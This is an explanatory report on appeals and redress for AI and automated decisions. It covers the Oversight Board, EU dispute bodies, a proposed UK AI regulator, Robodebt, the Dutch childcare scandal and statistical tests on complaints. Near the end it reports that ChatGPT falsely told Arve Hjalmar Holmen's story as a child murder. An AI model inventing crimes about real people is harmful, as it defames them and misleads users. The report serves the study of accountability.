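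A second complaint concerns money and information. Board member Afia Asantewaa Asare-Kyei acknowledges in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* (2026) that Meta created and funded the Board. The trust protects individual rulings better than it protects the Board's future, since Meta could let the Board shrink without breaking any promise about a particular case. The Board also depends on Meta for records. In 2021 it complained that Meta had not been fully open about cross-check, a system that gave prominent users' posts extra review and that Meta had not mentioned when referring the Trump case.

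Meta can also bypass the Board by changing its policies. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The Board later criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and without publishing any assessment of their effect on human rights. An appeal body's rulings have less effect if the operator can rewrite the rules soon afterwards, so the body's charter should require the operator to consult it before major policy changes.

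The best reply to the critics is that the realistic alternative to the Board in 2019 was probably no outside review of Meta's decisions. The Board has overruled the company many times and published its reasons. This is a fair defence of creating it, but a weaker argument for copying it in government, where tribunals and ombudsmen already exist and are not funded by the organisations they review.

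### The Board's move into AI

In 2026 the Board began to examine AI as well as posts. Its July report, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, assessed how large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, protect free expression. Bell (2026) writes in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* that the Board was trying to extend its influence beyond Meta. The report concerned leading models, most of which belong to companies that have never agreed to obey the Board.

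The follow-up showed that a private body can find out little without legal powers. The Board wanted to know whether governments press AI companies to change what chatbots say. According to Asare-Kyei, it made freedom of information requests in five countries, and all five were declined. An ombudsman or court with the right to demand documents might have learned more.

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would use advanced AI models to moderate posts. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) says the Board has had early, confidential access to this system and is writing guidance for the whole industry. The Board expects LLMs to explain decisions better, remove fewer posts wrongly and improve moderation in languages with little training data. It also warns that they can be biased, make things up, and misread sarcasm or coded language. It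 has asked the public how cases should reach human reviewers and how appeals should work.

Confidential access lets the Board see things Meta would not publish, but outsiders then have to trust the Board's account. The Board could reduce this problem by publishing its test methods and the share of errors it finds, even if Meta keeps the software secret.

On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board published an open letter to people building AI, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Nossel (2026) drew on experience as a Board member in *Tying Tech to the Mast* to assess what oversight of AI companies would need. The title refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. A company can similarly bind itself before it has a commercial reason to refuse.

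No AI developer appears to have accepted a board with binding power over how its models answer people. Meta's agreement covers posts on its platforms, and the access it has granted to a moderation system is a much smaller commitment. Other campaigns for independent oversight have mostly asked for something other than such a board. Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, compares four open letters from 2026, including one signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, and finds that all four treat independent oversight as essential. Two of them concentrate on outside experts who test models. They could find that a model misreads back payments, but they would not hear the appeal of a claimant who lost money as a result.

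A board for chatbots would also need different powers from Meta's board. Meta can restore a post it removed, but a chatbot may answer the same question differently the next time. If a board ruled that one answer about an election was biased, correcting it would help only the user who received it. To help anyone else, the board would have to rule on the developer's instructions to the model, or on test results across many similar questions. It would also need to take complaints from people who never use the chatbot, such as someone it falsely accuses of a crime.

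### Dispute bodies under the Digital Services Act

The European Union chose a different design for online platforms. Article 21 of its Digital Services Act lets users take disputes with a platform to a private body they choose from those that national regulators have certified. Users can appeal the removal of their own posts or the suspension of their accounts, and people who reported someone else's post can appeal if the platform left it up.

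To be certified, a body must be independent of both platforms and users, including financially, and must have the expertise to judge the disputes it accepts. It cannot tie its staff's pay to who wins. Certification lasts up to five years, and the regulator can withdraw it. The body normally has 90 days to decide a case, or 180 if the case is very complex.

The fee rules favour users. A body must charge them nothing or only a nominal amount. A platform that loses pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses, but a user who loses does not have to cover the platform's costs unless they clearly acted in bad faith. Appeals Centre Europe, a body certified in Ireland, planned when it opened in 2024 to charge platforms €95 a case and users €5, which it would refund if the user won.

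| | Meta's Oversight Board | Article 21 dispute bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the body | Meta set it up | A national regulator certifies it |
| Who pays | A trust that Meta funds | Mostly platforms, case by case |
| Which cases it takes | A few that it selects | Eligible disputes that users bring |
| Effect of a ruling | Binding on the post | Not binding |
| Wider powers | Recommends changes to the rules | Decides individual disputes |

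These bodies handle far more cases than the Board. According to the European Commission, they reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases. Appeals Centre Europe alone received almost 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025. Only about a third were eligible, and it issued some 1,500 decisions.

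Users won more than three-quarters of those decisions, but this reversal rate includes default wins in cases where a platform did not send the content for review. A default shows that the platform failed to cooperate, but not whether it was right about the post. Any body that publishes a reversal rate should count defaults separately.

The main weakness is that platforms can ignore the bodies' decisions. Article 21 requires platforms to engage with the bodies in good faith but does not let the bodies impose a solution. Article 24 requires each platform to publish the share of disputes in which it carried out the body's decision, which makes refusals visible. A user who is still unhappy can go to court. Publicity may be enough when the dispute is over a deleted holiday photo, but a claimant who can't pay rent needs an appeal body whose decisions bind the agency.

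Paying an appeals body by the case can bias it towards users, since ruling for them more often may attract more of them and earn it more fees, just as a board that relies on one company may be tempted to go easy on that company. Certification reduces this risk if the regulator checks a sample of decisions. The benefits agency could avoid it by assigning appeals to outside bodies at random and paying them the same amount whoever wins.

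Unlike a dispute body, a board can also recommend changes to the system that made the decision. If 500 people win separate disputes about the same faulty filter, each gets a post back, but the filter keeps making the same mistake. The Oversight Board could take one of those cases and recommend that Meta fix the filter. A good appeal system needs the dispute bodies' capacity to handle many cases, and someone with the power to act on errors that recur across them.

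### The Joint Committee's plan for an AI regulator

Britain already has several routes for complaints about AI, but no regulator dedicated to it. In February 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that people can sue for compensation, complain to the data protection regulator about their personal data, or bring a claim under employment law (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). The communications regulator, Ofcom, can act on problems with a platform's systems. Narayan thought these routes broadly covered the harms, but admitted that some worked much better than others. When asked whether they could cope with harm on a massive scale, he called this an "ongoing area of concern".

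If an AI refuses someone's benefits because of an incorrect bank record and also treats disabled people worse, the complaint concerns both data protection and equality. Computer Weekly reports that Ofcom, the data protection regulator and the equality commission have no power to approve or refuse new AI products. They can act on how an organisation uses a system, but often too late to help the first people it harms.

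In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that these gaps would leave some people harmed by AI without redress. The committee's report makes 20 formal recommendations, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. The committee wants a dedicated AI law that requires approval before anyone uses a high-risk system and places duties on both developers and the organisations that use their products. The law would also require operators to disclose when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people.

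The law would create a single independent regulator. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), it would be the central place to raise concerns about AI. It would also monitor harms, set codes of practice and transparency requirements, and punish wrongdoing. Rijo adds that it could take systems off the market. Campaigners at Open Rights Group had proposed a similar regulator eleven days earlier. According to MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026), that regulator would answer to Parliament and could block AI systems and require audits.

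A single contact point would spare claimants from guessing which regulator to approach, but it would not by itself get them a new decision. If a regulator fines the benefits agency £1 million, the claimant still needs someone to reverse the refusal. Parliament could let the regulator reverse refusals, but thousands of individual appeals might then crowd out its investigations. It would probably be better to send individual cases to a tribunal or ombudsman and require that body to report repeated faults to the regulator.

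The regulator's independence would depend on the same kinds of details as the Oversight Board's. If ministers could cut its budget, it might hesitate to act against a government department. Having it answer to Parliament, as proposed, addresses this better than placing it inside the department responsible for promoting the AI industry. The case against a new body is that existing regulators understand their own fields and another one could duplicate their work. The committee answers that nobody currently coordinates them.

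The government had two months to respond, but the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December, says the 14 November deadline passed without a reply. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* also reports no commitments. Both groups are campaigning for the law, but whether the government replied is easy to check. A second committee of MPs has raised the same problem. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists liability and redress among the gaps in Britain's approach to AI.

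### Whether an AI may decide appeals

An AI could read and answer an appeal within minutes. Someone who cannot pay the rent may be better off with a fairly good decision today than an excellent one in four months. An AI could also hear every appeal, whereas the Oversight Board hears almost none, and it might apply a rule more consistently than a dozen tired officers.

Appeal software may make the same mistake as the system that made the original decision. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This was more likely when the models shared a developer, but accurate models from different companies also tended to make the same errors. Buying the appeal software from another supplier therefore helps less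 than one might expect.

Suppose 240 of the benefits agency's 400 justified appeals involve back payments, which both AIs mistake for monthly income. The appeal AI corrects none of these and 90% of the other 160, so it corrects 144 errors, or 36% of the total. A human panel that corrected 80% of each group would correct 320. The appeal AI might still do better than the first system if it reads the claimant's letter explaining the payment. The agency can test this by running the appeal AI on old appeals with and without the claimant's new evidence.

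Some people object even to accurate AI judges. Many appeals depend on a standard such as whether a claimant had a "good reason" for missing an appointment. Deciding that a hospital visit counts and a broken alarm clock doesn't is partly a choice about how to treat people, and someone should have to answer for it. The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019 that, in a democracy, those who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves. Software doesn't meet that condition, because it will never need to claim benefits, as a human officer may one day.

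Another legal scholar, Eugene Volokh, took the opposite view the same year. He argued that if expert readers find an AI's written opinions as persuasive as those of human judges, people should be willing to accept the AI as a judge. On this view, the quality of the decision matters more than who made it. But a persuasive opinion can rest on a wrong fact, and a claimant may want a person to hear their case as well as good reasons for the decision.

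In 2025, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o, now an old model, a simulated war crimes appeal that American federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The model followed precedent, and its decisions didn't depend on whether the defendant was sympathetic. The judges had done roughly the opposite. Which of them people prefer may depend on whether they want equal treatment or think rules need room for mercy.

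European law already limits fully automated appeals. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act forbids platforms from deciding internal complaints by automated means alone, and requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions. When Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives someone a right to human intervention, review by a second algorithm does not satisfy it. In the United States, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator in 2025 for construction disputes that the parties agree to settle on documents alone. A human arbitrator reviews the AI's draft before issuing the award. Building firms can decline this service and choose another, but a benefits claimant usually has only one agency to deal with.

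The benefits agency could get much of the speed by letting AI allow appeals but never reject them. Suppose a tested AI correctly allows 360 of the 400 justified appeals and wrongly allows 40 of the other 800. The 400 claimants whose appeals it allows get an answer the same day, and people hear the remaining 800 appeals, including the 40 justified ones that the AI missed. At an hour each, the work falls from 1,200 hours to 800. The agency wrongly pays 40 people, and it should check a random sample of the appeals that the AI allows in case claimants learn which phrases get an appeal allowed.

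Appeals that depend on a judgment, such as whether the claimant had a "good reason", should go straight to a human panel. An AI could help the panel by finding similar past cases and putting the documents in order. The panel should read the claimant's letter first, because an AI summary could leave out an important sentence.

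## Correct the decision and compensate for the harm

Winning an appeal doesn't undo the harm done while the claimant waited. By the time the fictional benefits agency admits that it misread a back payment, the claimant may have missed two months' rent and taken out a loan. The local council may also have cut the claimant's discount because the agency told it about the refusal. Repairing these harms usually takes several remedies, and any of them can come too late.

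| Remedy | When a person needs it | Who must act | How delay defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending the decision | It will do harm before anyone can review it | The operator, or a court if the operator refuses | The family loses its home before the review ends |
| Reversing it | The decision was wrong | Whoever has the power to change it | The job or college place has gone to someone else |
| Correcting the record | A wrong figure or label is still on file | The operator, and whoever supplied the data | The next automated check repeats the mistake |
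| Telling third parties | Others received the decision or the data | The operator | They act on the error and pass it on |
| Restoring losses | The person lost money that the operator can return | The operator | Late fees and interest keep growing |
| Compensating | The harm is something nobody can return, such as an illness | The operator, or a court | Evidence disappears, and some victims die |
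| Apologising | The operator wronged the person | Someone senior enough to admit fault | It sounds forced after a court defeat |
| Preventing repetition | The same fault could harm others | The operator and the developer | Every week adds victims |

Suspending a decision costs the operator money when the decision turns out to be right. Suppose an agency decides to stop paying 300 claimants £800 a month, they all appeal, the appeals take two months, and 100 succeed. Continuing everyone's payments during the appeals would give £320,000 to the 200 people who lose. Stopping the payments would leave the other 100 without the £1,600 the agency owed each of them. The agency can recover overpayments in instalments, but it cannot undo the loss of a home that a family might suffer while its payments are stopped. The choice is easier with a disputed debt, because suspending collection only delays when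 the agency receives the money.

If the £3,000 is still on file as monthly income, the next automated check may undo the reversal. The agency should correct the figure, remove any fraud warning based on it, and tell everyone it sent the figure to. Article 19 of the GDPR requires organisations to tell recipients about a correction unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. An agency that keeps no list of recipients may find it impossible, so it should record recipients when it shares data.

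Restoring losses means repaying the costs the error caused as well as the missing benefit. If the claimant also paid £60 in late fees and £90 in interest on the loan, a payment of £1,600 leaves them £150 short. Compensation covers non-financial harm, such as two months of fearing eviction. Operators sometimes avoid apologising because they worry that a court will treat an apology as an admission of fault. In England and Wales, the Compensation Act 2006 reduces that risk by providing that an apology is not in itself an admission of negligence. A useful apology names the mistake, for example "we counted your back pay as monthly income".

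If the agency is wrongly refusing 77 people a week and takes ten weeks to repair the software, it will wrongly refuse another 770 people, even if it compensates the victims it already knows about. It should stop the AI from refusing the affected kind of claim as soon as it confirms the fault.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which billed welfare recipients for debts they often did not owe, shows how long redress can take even when the error is simple. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Federal Court judge Beach (2026) called it "a fiasco in public administration". Between about July 2015 and November 2019, the government spread a person's income from tax records evenly across a period and compared it with what the person had reported each fortnight.

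Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the other half while truthfully reporting no income. Averaging the year's A$26,000 would give A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person would seem to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. Officials asked people to explain such gaps and treated failure to explain them as proof of a debt. They then took the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

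In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might be unlawful because the rules referred to actual fortnightly income. The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, later found that by the start of 2017 it was apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal.

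Many appeals succeeded, but they did not stop the scheme. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging, yet the government kept using it on other people. An ombudsman also reported on the scheme, but the Royal Commission found that deception involving the Department of Social Services had influenced that report. The Commission also found that a minister had used information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism, and called this an abuse of power.

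The government wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that the government twice pursued Katherine Prygodicz, who led the class action, for more than A$14,000. Beach refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

| Date | Progress towards redress |
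|---|---|
| November 2019 | The scheme ends and the class action begins |
| June 2021 | The court approves a settlement of about A$112 million |
| July 2023 | The Royal Commission reports, after releasing thousands of documents |
| September 2024 | Two victims seek to reopen the settlement, using those documents |
| June 2026 | The court approves a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million |
| February 2027 | Expected date for completing the fixed payments |
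| July 2028 | Expected date for completing the individually assessed payments |

The new settlement sets aside A$475 million for compensation, up to A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs. According to LSJ's *Historic $475m Robodebt settlement to compensate victims for "crude and cruel" scheme*, the compensation is in addition to the wrongly collected money, which the government had already agreed to repay with interest. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The welfare package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

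Victims can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment, which reflects their harm more accurately but will probably take longer. Most of those who lost money to a false debt can take A$1,750 without proving further harm, and those who lost nothing overall can take A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them in some other way. An individual assessment could bring up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness, but it requires evidence. One person who objected to the settlement pointed out that many victims have no medical records because they were too poor to see a doctor at the time.

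People also had to apply for compensation. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) told victims that they would lose their right to it unless they registered by 6 March 2026, though the court later accepted forms received by 15 May. About 125,000 people registered, far fewer than the 433,000 the government had wrongly charged. The government knew which 381,000 people it had taken money from and could have paid them automatically, but giving each of them A$1,750 would have cost about A$667 million, more than the whole compensation fund.

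When announcing the settlement, the attorney-general called the scheme "illegal and immoral" and blamed the previous government's policies, according to Rowland's *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*. The apology is a clear admission that the state did wrong, but it would mean more from the people who ran the scheme.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority paid childcare benefits in advance and checked afterwards whether parents qualified. From 2013, it used software to score applications for risk, and officials examined those with high scores. The software treated dual and foreign nationality as signs of risk, according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 disputes over AI and other automated systems.

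Officials investigated parents based on the score. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 might have to repay all €10,000, and many families fell deep into debt.

Parents were the first to notice the problem. In 2014 the authority stopped the benefits of families who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven, and their lawyer began to challenge the decisions. The National Ombudsman took up the families' case in 2017 and recommended compensation, but could not order it. Parents who went to court usually lost, because the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. In Australia the government had continued despite a tribunal's correct reading of the law, whereas in the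 Netherlands an independent court upheld the harmful rule.

An audit confirmed the discrimination in 2019, and the government resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry. It promised €30,000 to each wronged parent and more to those with larger losses. For the nearly 35,000 wrongly accused parents, the flat payments alone would cost about €1.05 billion. Pi and colleagues describe compensation and reform as continuing since 2021, so redress was still unfinished 13 years after the first wrongful demands.

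### What carries over to present AI

Robodebt and the Dutch system were much simpler than today's AI. Robodebt depended on a rule anyone could check with a calculator, and the Dutch software produced a risk score for officials to act on. Neither could read a payslip or hold a conversation. A modern system that reads documents might have detected that someone had worked for only half the year and avoided Robodebt's basic error.

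But better software would not have fixed people's decisions about how to use it. Australian officials made recipients disprove the debts, and the Dutch authority reclaimed a year's money over a small gap in the paperwork. An agency could do either even with an excellent AI. Robodebt also continued after officials knew about the fault, so a more accurate system would not have helped unless someone had been willing to stop it when it went wrong.

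Redress may be harder with current AI because its errors are less regular. Everyone whose income Robodebt averaged had the same problem, so one legal argument covered them all. A language model might misread one claimant's back payment and correctly interpret another's because their letters are worded differently. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time someone complains. For every decision, the benefits agency should keep the documents the AI read, its output and the version of the model. Without these, the agency may not be able to tell why it refused someone or who else needs the same remedy.

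### How operators resist, and rules that could stop them

Pi and colleagues found six tactics that organisations used when people challenged their systems. The examples come from news reports, court documents and official statements. The table pairs each tactic with a rule that a law, contract or appeals policy could include.

| Tactic | Example | Rule that counters it |
|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity" | The operator answers to the person harmed, then settles with the developer |
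| Denying or playing down harm | Arkansas officials stressed that some people had gained hours of home care, while nearly half had lost many | The operator must disclose how many people lost out, and by how much |
| Restricting challenge | Arkansas argued that people must finish its own appeals process before going to court | People may go to court if the operator misses a short deadline |
| Justifying the algorithm | The British prime minister called the 2020 exam grading algorithm "robust" | The operator must prove that the disputed decision is right, whatever the system's average accuracy |
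| Avoiding scrutiny | Idaho claimed that its formula for disabled people's care budgets was a trade secret | The operator must show the formula to an independent expert in confidence, or lose the case |
| Conceding strategically or delaying | Amazon appealed against a French fine for monitoring workers and continued the practice | The operator must suspend the practice during an appeal unless a court allows it to continue |

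Shifting the burden of proof would have changed Robodebt the most. If officials had needed evidence of what each person earned in each fortnight, averaging would not have been enough to create a debt. Under this rule, some people who were overpaid will keep the money when records are missing. An agency could limit this by asking employers for payslips, which it can usually do more easily than a claimant who left the job years ago.

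Operators are sometimes right to blame the people who use a system, as Pi and colleagues accept. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a pregnant woman because of a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief blamed poor investigative work. But an operator that blames its staff should have to show that they had the time, information and authority to catch the mistake.

### Why victories are often partial or reversed

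Organisations in the study were more likely to drop a system or project than to pay the people it had harmed. Pi and colleagues classified 16 of the 43 disputes as ending with the system or project at least partly abandoned, but only seven as bringing restitution or compensation. Sixteen of the 43 were still going on in 2026. These figures don't show how often challenges succeed in general, because the researchers chose well-documented cases that had attracted public attention, and some of the people involved were not asking for money.

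Some victories came quickly. In 2020 Stanford's hospital system used an algorithm that put most of its junior doctors too far down the queue for COVID-19 vaccines. The hospital system apologised and dropped the algorithm within days. The harm was obvious, everyone knew who was responsible, and staff could easily draw up a new list by hand. British students also had the grades from their teachers restored within days of the results, because the teachers had already submitted them.

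An operator has a reason to concede as little as possible when the old system is cheaper or more convenient. Arkansas restored benefits to some of the people who sued over its home-care algorithm but resisted an audit of the whole system. The state replaced the algorithm in 2019, but a settlement requiring damages and wider reforms came only in 2023, seven years after the cuts.

A remedy can be delayed for years after a win in court, as happened in Idaho. People who received care sued in 2012 over the formula that set their care budgets. When the state would not reveal how the formula worked, they argued instead that the state had denied them a fair chance to challenge cuts to their budgets. In a 2017 settlement, Idaho agreed to replace the formula and improve appeals. In March 2025 a court found the state in contempt for its delays and appointed an official to supervise the work, which was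 still incomplete in 2026.

Opponents can also undo a reform. In 2019, San Francisco banned its government from using facial recognition and required public approval for new surveillance tools. In 2024, voters weakened that oversight by letting the police use a new tool for up to a year before seeking approval.

Pi and colleagues therefore treat carrying out a ruling as a separate stage that needs its own pressure. A settlement with the benefits agency could set a date for each repair, name an outside monitor and require a payment to every affected claimant for each week of delay. The settlement should also cover any replacement system, since the agency could otherwise buy new software with the same problem.

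### When a chatbot makes a false statement about someone

The benefits agency can find a wrong income figure and change it, but a chatbot's false statement may exist only in the conversation where it appeared, and the chatbot could repeat it to someone else. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who was not a public figure, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. ChatGPT had invented the crimes, but it correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons.

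Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a template reply, according to *Complaint* (2025) by noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation. noyb took the case to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025, arguing that OpenAI had broken the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and adjust its model, to limit the company's use of Holmen's data during the investigation, and to consider a fine.

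The complaint has not produced a ruling. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had taken the lead by June 2025, according to noyb's case log, and was still handling the case in October 2026, according to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*. An earlier complaint about inaccurate ChatGPT answers also moved to Ireland, from Austria, and was still pending more than a year and a half after noyb filed it, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

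While the case was still open, ChatGPT received an update that let it search the web. It then no longer identified Holmen as a murderer, but noyb maintained that the false information was still in the system (Dawn, 2025). The disagreement is hard to settle because a language model does not store a separate record for each person. It generates text from patterns it learned in training, so it can invent a crime that appeared nowhere in its training data. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* explains that a developer can block a chatbot from giving certain answers but cannot delete the data afterwards. Blocking a name may also suppress true answers, including those about other people with the same name.

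It is also hard to prove what happened. The Decoder reports in *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* that journalists could not reproduce the accusation with ChatGPT or four other chatbots. noyb published a screenshot but not the whole conversation, so outsiders cannot tell whether Holmen's earlier questions influenced the answer. noyb says ChatGPT's memory of previous chats was off. Anyone who finds a false statement about themselves should save the full conversation, and a developer should have to preserve its own copy once it receives a complaint.

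A few answers that omit the accusation do not show that a correction worked. If a chatbot repeats the accusation in 1% of its answers, a tester who asks 100 questions has a 37% chance of never seeing it. With 300 questions, the chance falls to about 5%. The developer should also vary the wording and language of the questions, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

Another complaint shows how little people may be able to find out about the use of their data. In June 2023 someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data it had used to train its models. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI replied that its training data is not indexed by person, and that it could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but not for every mention of someone. It searched for this person's email address, found nothing,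 and promised to filter their verified data out of future training. This may help with later models but does not change models already in use.

The law is also unsettled on whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data. Jansen suggests that the answer depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. If it is not personal data, the GDPR's right to correction would not apply, and the person might have to sue for defamation instead. Telling third parties is also difficult. OpenAI could search its users' conversations for people who had received the accusation, but that would intrude on those users' privacy.

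Regulators can sometimes act much faster. In 2024 the Data Protection Commission went to Ireland's High Court over the social network X's use of Europeans' data to train its chatbot, Grok. X agreed to stop, and the Commission closed the case the following month, according to The Record's *European data privacy watchdog closes case against X*. That dispute was about collecting data, which a company can just stop doing. But a regulator could act as urgently on a false accusation of murder. It could ask the developer to block the accusation within days, then take longer to decide whether the company broke the law.

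## Use complaints to find faults in the system

Settling appeals one at a time can leave the fault that caused them uncorrected. In the earlier invented example, the benefits agency's software misread 600 people's back payments, but the agency corrected only the files of the 60 who complained.

Staff tend to miss a cause shared by many appeals because they handle each appeal separately. Ten officers might take six of the 60 cases each, and an officer's job ends when the file is corrected, so managers see 60 solved problems. Managers also have little financial reason to look further, since paying 60 people £150 each costs £9,000, which may be less than repairing the software.

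The Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), an independent body that settles disputes between financial firms and their customers, often sees firms treat complaints as isolated events and miss early signs of a flawed policy or process, as its *Systemic Issues Insights Report* (2026) describes. Some complaint systems encourage this. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the company concerned, which has to respond. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) note in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that this process focuses on individual complaints, but that researchers who analysed the complaints together found worrying trends.

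Complaints can also reveal faults that automatic monitoring misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

### From a complaint to a repair

The agency needs a process that leads from complaints to changes in the software. It could have eight steps.

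1. Staff record every complaint and appeal in the same format.
2. An analyst groups complaints that may share a cause, such as those about one-off payments.
3. A statistical test shows whether some claimants complain more than their numbers would suggest.
4. Investigators check a sample of decisions to find out whether there is a fault and what causes it.
5. A named manager, who can pause the software, must respond to the findings by a deadline.
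6. The agency or the developer corrects the fault and tests the correction.
7. The agency reopens similar cases, including those of people who never complained.
8. The agency publishes what went wrong, how many people it affected and what has changed.

The agency doesn't always need the statistical test. AFCA advises firms that even a single complaint can point to a fault that affects other customers. If one letter shows that the software counted the same payslip twice, the agency can look for the cause that day.

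### What to record

According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a reporting system has to specify which events to report, what information to include, who must or may report, and who receives the reports. Small gaps in a form can make records hard to compare. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's draft form for AI incidents includes an "end date" field without defining it. One company might enter the day it fixed the software, and another the day it finished compensating people.

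For each complaint, the benefits agency could record the decision's reference number and date, the software version, the figure in dispute, the claimant's explanation and the outcome. It should also record the complaints it rejects, because a pattern among them may show that it was wrong to reject them. Analysts can then use software to group the written explanations. Dai and Raji's team describe a hospital system that did this with clinicians' comments on an AI note-taking tool and found types of error that might affect patient safety.

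The agency must also record how many decisions it makes. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that a raw count of incidents doesn't separate how often a system causes harm from how widely people use it and how readily they report problems. If complaints rise from 100 to 150 while AI decisions rise from 100,000 to 200,000, the complaint rate falls from 1 to 0.75 per 1,000 decisions.

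### A test that can run after every report

Twenty complaints from shift workers could mean that the software misreads their pay, or that many of the agency's claimants are shift workers. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to tell the difference while reports are still arriving.

The method starts with a reference population, which is everyone who could have had the problem, such as all loan applicants or everyone who received a vaccine. The analyst sorts this population into groups, which can overlap, and calculates each group's share of the population, *μ*₀. The analyst can define groups by age, sex or race, or by something like the batch a medicine came from. The benefits agency could define them by software version or type of income.

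The analyst then chooses *β*, the degree of overrepresentation that would be worrying. For each group, the null hypothesis is that its share of the reports is no more than *β* × *μ*₀. If *β* is 1.5 and a group makes up 20% of the population, the analyst tests for evidence that the group files more than 30% of reports.

In the version that performed best overall, the evidence against each null hypothesis starts at 1 and changes with every report:

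new evidence = old evidence × (1 + *λ* × (*x* − *β* × *μ*₀))

Here *x* is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise. The number *λ*, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the report affects the evidence. The software sets *λ* using only earlier reports.

The calculation works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis, starting with £1. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets make no money on average, however the gambler varies the stakes, and the chance that the £1 ever grows to £20 is at most 5%. An analyst who raises the alarm only at £20 can therefore check after every report and still have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. With an ordinary statistical test, each extra check increases that chance.

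Testing many groups also makes a false alarm more likely, so the method multiplies the threshold by the number of groups. With 30 groups and a 5% error rate, the threshold is 600, which keeps the chance of ever wrongly flagging any group to at most 5%.

### A worked example

Suppose shift workers make up 20% of the benefits agency's applicants but file 35 of the first 100 reports. Before any reports arrived, the agency had decided to compare two possibilities: that shift workers' true share of reports is 20%, in line with their numbers, or that it is 35%. Each report from a shift worker multiplies the evidence by 0.35/0.20, or 1.75. Each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.65/0.80, or 0.8125. After 100 reports, the likelihood ratio is:

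(0.35/0.20)³⁵ × (0.65/0.80)⁶⁵ ≈ 441

These reports are about 441 times as likely if the true share is 35% as if it is 20%. That is far above the threshold of 20 for a 5% error rate. If the reports had arrived in steady proportions, the ratio would have passed 20 after about 50 of them. But if the agency had been testing 30 groups, the threshold would have been 600, and the agency would have had to wait for more reports.

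This is the same calculation as the betting formula, with *β* set to 1 and *λ* fixed at 0.9375. The agency has to choose the 35% before seeing the reports. Otherwise, it would be fitting the bet to the result, and the 5% guarantee would no longer hold. The full method adjusts *λ* as reports come in, so the agency doesn't have to guess.

### When a group is just more likely to report

The test shows that shift workers file more than their share of reports, but it doesn't show why. For example, a trade union might have told its members how to complain. The table shows how the evidence changes if the software harms shift workers no more often than anyone else, but harmed shift workers are more likely to report it.

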